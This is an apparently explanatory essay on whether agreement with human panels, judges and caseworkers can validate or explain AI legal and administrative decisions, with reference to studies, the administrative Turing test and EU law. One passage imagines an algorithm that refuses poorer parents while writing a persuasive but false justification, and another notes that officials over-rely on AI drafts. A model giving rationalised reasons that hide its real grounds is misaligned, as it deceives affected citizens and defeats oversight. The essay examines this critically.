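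On the other reading, the judges were right to depart from what the researchers counted as the law. Posner and Saran give two reasons to take this reading seriously. First, a standard such as South Dakota's gives judges discretion, so a judge who weighs the connections differently hasn't necessarily broken it. Second, a long tradition called *legal realism* holds that judges depart from rules for moral and practical reasons, and that doing so may help the law develop and keep the public's trust. A judge who thinks it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's damages by two thirds may have found a legitimate way to avoid doing so.

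The evidence partly fits this reading. A preference for full compensation could express a view about justice, but it could also be a bias toward plaintiffs. Applying the place-of-accident rule in South Dakota is harder to explain as a pursuit of justice, since it led to the cap in half of those cases. It looks more like an old habit or a misreading of an unfamiliar standard. If judges were departing from the law to do justice between these two people, we would expect their decisions to depend on which one was the drug dealer and which the paramedic, but they didn't.

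Posner also argues against treating GPT's obedience to precedent as a strength. In a 2026 lecture that the University of Chicago Law School reports in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that models decide like law students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, but mainly because students lack experience with evidence, witnesses and running a trial. That doesn't mean students are wrong to follow precedent. We can conclude that GPT-4o judged this appeal worse than the judges did only if we assume that the judges decided it well, which is the point in dispute.

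Klerman and Spamann's experiment can't show which of the two readings is right because each judge saw only one version of the case. A researcher could give the same judge several versions, as in a noise audit, and repeat some of them later. Judges with a considered objection to the cap would avoid it consistently, while confused judges would not. The researcher could also ask judges, before they saw any facts, whether South Dakota's standard lets a court refuse to apply a cap it considers unjust.

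### Law against justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conflict between rules and fairness on a much larger scale. In six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges. In each experiment, participants read short cases in which applying the rule could conflict with doing justice.

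People balanced law and justice, but the models mostly did not. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. The models became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for the parties, or when asked to predict a judge's decision instead of deciding the case themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people.

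This could be a fault in the instructions as much as in the models. A human judge told to "follow the law" knows without being told that the profession allows some flexibility, but a model may take the words literally. Newer models may interpret the instruction differently, so these results may not hold for them.

The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Katz and Zamir consider consistency generally a virtue but also discuss its drawbacks. One drawback is that a single error can affect every case. If one judge in ten misreads a rule, nine tenths of the parties are unaffected, and the conflicting judgments may prompt an appeal court to step in. But if every court uses the same model and it misreads the rule, everyone gets the wrong decision, and there are no conflicting judgments to draw an appeal court's attention.

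### When people's judgment is the standard

For some questions, the correct answer depends partly on what people think. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have thought or done, for instance when deciding whether a driver was careless or what an advertisement promised. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) investigates whether LLMs can predict such judgments, since surveys are expensive and judges who rely on their own intuitions may mistake an elite view for a common one. Duke University researchers compared chatbots with people on reasonableness and found that the chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026).

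If the question is how ordinary people would understand an advertisement, a model that disagrees with a large and representative panel is wrong. No one can defend its answer as a better reading of the text, because all that matters here is how people understand the text. The first premise of the argument from agreement is then true almost by definition, provided the panel consists of ordinary people and not, for example, law professors.

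What most people would do isn't always reasonable, though. A court may find speeding near a school careless even if most drivers in the town do it. A model that classifies it as careless departs from common practice without making a mistake about the law.

### When a departure counts against the model

When a model and a panel disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, the panel's votes help to show which is wrong. Suppose the panel has five people who are each right in 80% of cases, and the model is right in 90%. If all the errors are independent and both answers are equally likely at the start, the chance that the model is right depends heavily on how the panel split.

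| Panel's vote, with the model siding against the majority | Chance that the model is right |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1% |
| 4 to 1 | 12% |
| 3 to 2 | 69% |

Counting all of a model's disagreements with a human panel equally wastes information. Disagreement with a unanimous panel is strong evidence that the model made a mistake, but disagreement with a bare majority may be a sign that the model is doing well. Unanimity is much weaker evidence if the panel members all learned the same mistaken rule.

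What makes an answer correct matters as much as the vote.

| What makes the answer correct | The departure counts against the model if | It does not count against the model if |
|---|---|---|
| How people react | The panel represents the right people and largely agrees | The panel is split, or consists of the wrong people |
| A later outcome | The people prove right more often in the disputed cases, allowing for the cost of each mistake | The model proves right more often, allowing for those costs |
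| A rule that settles the case | The people applied the rule correctly | The people misapplied it, or followed something the rule excludes |
| A standard that leaves discretion | The people used that discretion for considerations the model ignored and should have weighed | The model's answer is also within the range the standard allows |

Sometimes the outcome can't be observed, as with people who receive cash bail, or there is no agreement on what the rule requires. If the model and the panel disagree in such cases, that is a reason to investigate but not yet evidence against either. The panel deserves more trust if its members had relevant information that the model lacked, as the emergency doctors probably did.

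By these tests, GPT-5's departures from the judges in the Wyoming cases do not count against it, unless one thinks a judge may set aside a clear rule to avoid an unjust result. In the South Dakota cases, the precedents favoured GPT-5's answer, but a judge could have weighed the two states' connections with the accident differently and still stayed within the standard, so agreement with GPT-5 isn't a good measure of the judges' competence either.

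## Whether human decisions can explain a model's decision

Even when a model agrees with human decision makers in nearly every case, people it turns down will still want to know why. The *cause* of a decision is whatever produced it. A *justification* is a set of reasons that would make the decision right, whether or not they produced it. *Evidence of soundness* shows that the procedure usually gives good decisions.

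An example from Danish welfare law, which *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) uses throughout, helps to distinguish these. Danish municipalities compensate parents for earnings they lose by caring at home for a child with a substantial and permanent impairment or a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". The illness must make home care necessary. In the example, the municipality refuses an applicant, Parent A, because it does not consider the child's illness serious enough.

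Suppose a model made that decision. The cause might be the child's diagnosis or something irrelevant. Olsen and colleagues mention that a program can learn from past cases to rely on the applicant's income, or even on the punctuation in the case notes. The justification would be that, given the facts in the file, the statute doesn't cover the illness. Evidence of soundness might be that the appeals board overturned only 3% of the model's decisions last year. That figure doesn't help Parent A much, because it has no bearing on whether this child is seriously ill.

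### What a panel can add to a single case

Suppose the municipality gives Parent A's file to ten caseworkers who have not seen the model's answer. Seven refuse the application and three approve it. Five of the seven point out that no doctor has confirmed that the illness will be long-term, and the other two think the child could attend a nursery, which would make home care unnecessary.

If the caseworkers' reasons fit the statute and the file, the municipality could adopt them as its own grounds for upholding the refusal, but it could not honestly present them as the model's reasons. The caseworkers reached the same answer for two different reasons, so no one can infer the model's reasons from its answer alone.

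The seven-to-three split shows that the case is contestable. That would help Parent A decide whether to appeal, and it would give the municipality a reason to have a senior official review the file. But the split does not explain why the model decided as it did.

The municipality then gives the same file, with an added doctor's letter saying that the illness will last for years, to ten other caseworkers, because the original ten would remember their first answers. Two of the new group refuse, compared with seven of the original ten. The letter seems to affect people's decisions, although with ten in each group the difference could still be chance (p = 0.07 on Fisher's exact test).

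Running the model on both files takes little effort. If it refuses both, the missing letter can't fully account for its refusal, no matter how many caseworkers relied on it. The municipality can also change the parent's income or correct the punctuation. If either change reverses the model's decision, the municipality has found a cause that the panel could not have revealed.

| What the panel supplies | Cause of the model's decision | Justification | Evidence of soundness |
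|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons people gave for the same answer | None | Possible grounds, which someone must check against the law and the facts | Little |
| The spread of people's answers | None | Shows whether the case is contestable | A little from one case, more from many |
| Pairs of cases that differ in one fact | None, until the model decides the same pairs | Shows which facts people treat as decisive | Over many pairs, shows whether the model responds to the same facts |

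### The administrative Turing test

Olsen and colleagues propose a way of using human decisions to check the reasons an algorithm gives. They adapted it from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Their *administrative Turing test* works as follows:

1. The authority gives a share of its cases, "say 10%", to both a caseworker and an algorithm.
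2. Each drafts a decision with reasons.
3. An official who does not know which draft is which finalises the decision, using the draft that is more convincing and would better explain the outcome to the citizen.
4. The authority adds the final decision to the algorithm's training data.

A standard format for drafts would make the author harder to recognise by style. Hiding the source has the same purpose as in the blinded MYCIN study, but here the judge's choice also decides a real person's claim.

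In a companion proposal, the authority randomly assigns about 80% of cases to the algorithm for drafting and 20% to caseworkers. A caseworker reviews and signs every decision. The human-drafted share is meant to keep the algorithm from learning mostly from its own output. Caseworkers respond to changes that past decisions don't reflect, such as a new policy or a new way of diagnosing an illness. An algorithm that learned only from old decisions, or from its own drafts, would keep applying the old policy or diagnostic practice.

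An authority could combine the two proposals. Out of 10,000 cases, 1,000 would get two drafts. Of the other 9,000, the algorithm would draft 7,200 and caseworkers 1,800. So for 72% of applicants, no person would independently draft a decision. The 1,800 would still be a useful control group because the assignment is random. If 40% of the algorithm's cases ended in refusal and only 30% of the caseworkers' did, the authority would know to investigate. But caseworkers who spend most of their week reviewing the algorithm's drafts may start to adopt its wording and reasoning, and their own drafts would no longer show how caseworkers decide unaided.

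The paper describes two standards for passing. In the introduction, the algorithm may be used only if a caseworker "cannot immediately tell the difference" between the drafts, while in the detailed proposal the official chooses the more convincing one. An algorithm can meet either standard and fail the other. If officials recognise the algorithm's drafts 90% of the time because those drafts cite more past cases, but prefer them 70% of the time, it fails the first standard and meets the second. If officials can't tell the drafts apart but choose the caseworker's 80% of the time, it meets only the first.

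Being convincing is the more useful standard, because a draft that only resembles a caseworker's doesn't help Parent A. The paper sets no pass rate, number of cases or margin for either standard. An authority would have to choose these before seeing any results, as in a non-inferiority test.

Olsen and colleagues proposed the test but did not report a trial. Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt presented it again in Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022), still as a proposal. They added that it suits only a small set of decisions, which officials make by reading files and looking up similar past cases. They gave planning applications, consumer complaints and some benefits as examples.

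Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposed a similar contest for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). A program and several human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human competitor. The panel makes the result depend less on one official's taste, and the several competitors show what ordinary human work is like. Volokh argues that we should assess an AI judge by whether its opinions persuade, not by whether it reasons as a person does.

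Persuasiveness is a flawed test because a good advocate can be persuasive for either side. Volokh imagines that the technology will write lawyers' briefs before it writes judges' opinions. A program that can write a winning brief for either party can presumably also write a persuasive opinion for whichever party it has decided should win.

### The argument premise by premise

Olsen and colleagues want to show that an authority may use an algorithm whose workings nobody can follow. Their argument has four premises:

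1. When an authority decides a citizen's case, the law requires it to give reasons: the legal basis, the relevant facts, and how it connected them.
2. The law does not require it to describe what happened in the official's brain.
3. The same standard should apply when an algorithm helps to make the decision.
4. A blind comparison with caseworkers' drafts shows whether the algorithm's drafts meet that standard.

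The authority therefore owes Parent A reasons, but not an account of the algorithm's calculations.

The first premise is well supported. Olsen and colleagues find some version of this duty in Denmark, Germany, France, the UK, EU law and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Its main purpose is to let people challenge decisions. In *Hentrich v France*, the human rights court objected to reasons that were "too summary and general" for the applicant to contest. A printout of a neural network's weights would not help Parent A either, because it would not show them what to argue about.

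The second premise is true, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because courts do care whether the stated reasons were the real ones, even though they don't examine an official's brain. Danish law requires an authority's explanation to be truthful as well as sufficient. If the official had admitted in an email to refusing Parent A because of her religion, the official could hardly save the decision by pointing to the missing doctor's letter.

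That is also the main difficulty with the fourth premise, because a convincing reason may not be the true one. Suppose the algorithm tends to refuse poorer parents and then writes a fluent paragraph citing the missing letter. The paragraph may be correct about the statute, so the refusal might even be right when considered alone. An official would see the injustice only by comparing the case with that of a richer parent who also had no letter but got the money, so comparing two drafts on one case would not reveal it. Feeding the winning decisions back into the training data could make this worse, because the algorithm would learn what convinces officials.

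The best reply is that the official decides, so the reasons that count are the ones the official accepted. This works if the official would have rejected a bad draft. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment that gives reason to doubt that they would. 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Those whose system was right 85% of the time did worse, and put in less effort, than those whose system was right 75% of the time. In the administrative Turing test, the official at least has a rival draft to compare, but in the 7,200 cases where only the algorithm wrote a draft, nothing prompts the official to reconsider it.

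Another objection is that success across many cases doesn't explain any one of them. Suppose officials prefer the algorithm's draft in 600 of the 1,000 double-drafted cases. That is good evidence that its drafts are generally sound, but Parent A's child may have a rare illness, and those 600 cases might include only five of the 50 that involved rare illnesses.

This objection does not defeat the proposal, because Olsen and colleagues don't offer the pass rate as Parent A's explanation. The draft contains its own reasons, and the test is meant to show that such drafts are usually good enough. But the objection does rule out answering an appeal with the algorithm's test results.

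The test also hides disagreement. It collects one human draft per case, but another caseworker might have decided differently, as three of the ten did in the earlier example. When the caseworker and the algorithm reach opposite results, the official picks one draft, and Parent A sees only the reasons in that draft. The rejected draft gives reasons for the other outcome, so Parent A's lawyer would want to read it. An authority that used the test could keep the rejected drafts and release them on appeal, or send every case with opposite results to a second official.

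The Verfassungsblog article also acknowledges that many refusals today consist of standard text that quotes the rules and states vaguely that the applicant did not meet them. If these refusals set the human standard, an algorithm can easily meet it, and using it as the benchmark may make authorities even less willing to explain their decisions properly.

### Law professors and model answers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of choosing the more convincing text on a large scale, though not with official decisions. The researchers recruited 16 professors who teach contract law from the same casebook at 14 American law schools. The professors wrote questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor then answered ten questions written by others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all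 40, as did NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook.

The professors then compared anonymous pairs of answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie, and they never judged their own answers. They made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two models. When comparing a professor's answer with a model's, they chose the model's 75% of the time on average. All 16 professors preferred the models' answers overall, with the lowest rate at 56%. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers, though the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

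The professors were at a disadvantage because they were supposed to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and do no research. Longer answers also tended to win, although Salinas and colleagues found that length and other surface features accounted for only part of the models' lead. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared, so today's gap is probably no smaller.

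The experiment shows that models can write legal reasons that experts prefer to their colleagues' quick answers. The models' lead was nearly as large on hypothetical cases, where a student must apply the law to new facts, as on recall questions. A current model would therefore have a good chance of passing the "more convincing" version of the administrative Turing test on routine files.

The judges' choices are much weaker evidence that the reasons are correct, because the judges picked the answer they would give a student rather than the one they thought legally right. Their choices provide no evidence about whether the reasons led to a decision. The models were answering questions, not explaining earlier decisions, so the study could not have detected a model giving a good reason for a choice it had made on other grounds.

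Salinas and colleagues argue that the judges were applying a shared professional standard, because they agreed more often than a common preference for the models' answers would produce. The evidence for this is weaker on hypothetical cases than on policy questions. On hypothetical cases, Gemini won 74% of its comparisons with professors. Two judges who each preferred it at that rate, and otherwise chose independently, would agree 0.74² + 0.26² = 62% of the time. The judges agreed about 65% of the time, which is hardly more. On policy questions, they agreed about 77% of the time.

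Researchers could learn more about official decisions by changing the experiment so that a model writes the best possible refusal and the best possible approval for the same file, and officials rate each one separately. If officials found both convincing, a convincing draft would be little evidence that the model had reached the right result.

### Is it a double standard?

There is a separate literature on the third premise, that people and algorithms should meet the same standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent people are. For example, a judge may decide on a fair result first and then look for a precedent to support it. They also quote a researcher who thinks that a human credit checker decides largely on the first few seconds and on how well dressed the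 applicant is.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that the explanations people give each other are useful because they leave out how the brain works. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, a friend who asks why doesn't need a description of her neurons. They borrow here from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a thing's behaviour by its physics, by its design, and by its beliefs and desires. They place official reasons at the level of beliefs and desires, and think explanations of algorithms should aim for something similar. In their view, more important decisions may call for more transparency, but the standard should be the same whether a person or a machine decides. But they think a higher standard for AI would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

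They recommend explanations that describe how the algorithm itself behaves, and do not suggest that people's reasons could stand in for the algorithm's. For example, an explanation could tell a driver which factors raised the price of her insurance, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. One style on their list comes closer to borrowing from a human panel, because it tells the driver about Claire, a similar customer who had an accident the following year. But Claire's accident could make the price seem reasonable even if it had little influence on the price.

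Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that explanations of design are sometimes the ones that matter. They discuss a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor gave its automatic stability system false readings. Investigators needed to find the flaw in the design, which was its heavy reliance on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down would be accurate but would leave out that flaw. Engineers can also inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold us more responsible for how algorithms decide than for how people do.

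Asking who needs the explanation resolves much of this disagreement. Parent A needs grounds she can contest, and knowing how the system works internally would not help her. An auditor who wants to know whether the system treats poor parents worse may well need to examine its internal workings, or at least test it systematically.

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) makes a different argument, which matters more for human panels: giving a reason changes what people do next, because they try to live up to it. He accepts that people often misreport their reasons. In one well-known experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice and explained a choice they had never made. Even so, a caseworker who tells Parent A that the doctor's letter was missing has more or less committed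 to reconsidering if she brings one. Systems that generate explanations for an opaque model create no such commitment.

This is a strong argument against using a panel's reasons to explain a model's decision. The caseworkers who cited the missing letter would probably act on that reason next time, but the model didn't give that reason and may refuse Parent A again when she returns with the letter. An authority can check this by running the model with the letter added. If the model passes many such checks, the reasons stated for its decisions are a dependable guide to its behaviour, even if it has nothing like a human sense of commitment.

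In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill concedes that AI may be as transparent as people but argues that its hidden processes are more dangerous. He claims that people's hidden processes are stable, safe, and much the same in everyone, while those of AI systems vary with their data and goals and may produce new forms of discrimination. The claim that these processes are much the same in everyone is hard to reconcile with how widely federal judges differed in sentencing the same defendants. Hill's concern about unfamiliar errors is more convincing. We know roughly what to look for in a prejudiced or tired caseworker, but few people would think to check whether a model's refusal depended on punctuation.

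### What EU law now requires

When Olsen and colleagues wrote, there was little case law on automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects, and Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The team expected a system in which a person finalises every decision would avoid the legal problems of full automation.

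After *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a human signature at the end of the process is not always enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In that case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the credit scores that SCHUFA, a German company, calculates for lenders. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A court might reason the same way about an algorithm's drafts if officials signed nearly all of them unchanged, though it has not yet had to decide that.

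In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or the supervisory authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

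The ruling supports Olsen and colleagues on one point, that mathematics is no explanation for the person affected. The words "actually applied" count against explaining an automated decision with a human panel, because a panel's reasons show how its members decided. Telling the customer that seven of ten credit officers would also have refused him might reassure him that the result was reasonable, but it would not describe how Dun & Bradstreet reached it. Changing one fact in his file and running the assessment again comes much closer to what the court suggested.

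The EU's AI Act adds a right that does not depend on full automation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes they harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, so it would probably cover Parent A. (The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for this right, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems.)

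Article 86 conflicts with one feature of the original proposal. Olsen and colleagues wanted drafting to stay anonymous, and accepted that people like Parent A could not find out how the authority had produced their decision. An authority that must explain the AI system's role can't withhold that information. It could still hide the source of each draft from the official until they sign, provided it records which draft came from the algorithm and tells Parent A when she asks.

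### Leaving refusals to people

Human reasons explain a decision when a person made it. Buijsman builds on this to argue against the view that only accuracy matters. Someone who contests a decision may agree with the authority about every fact and object only to its reasoning, and accuracy figures don't address that objection. He doubts that current methods can explain opaque models well enough, so he looks for ways to use such models without explaining them.

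One of his examples is a health insurer that uses a model to screen claims. If a claim scores high enough, the insurer pays it automatically and checks a sample later. Employees decide the rest without help from AI, on the understanding that these claims are complicated and need human attention. They approve a sizable share. Each refusal therefore comes from someone who examined the claim and can explain why they refused it.

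Parent A's municipality could do the same. If the model approved 6,000 of 10,000 applications, caseworkers would decide the other 4,000 on their own. This would save less labour than having the algorithm draft most decisions, and only spot checks would reveal mistaken approvals, because applicants rarely contest an approval. Caseworkers would also know that the model had not approved any of the applications they received, which might incline them to refuse. The municipality could weaken that signal by mixing in some unmarked applications that the model would have approved. It would then also learn how often caseworkers refuse such applications.
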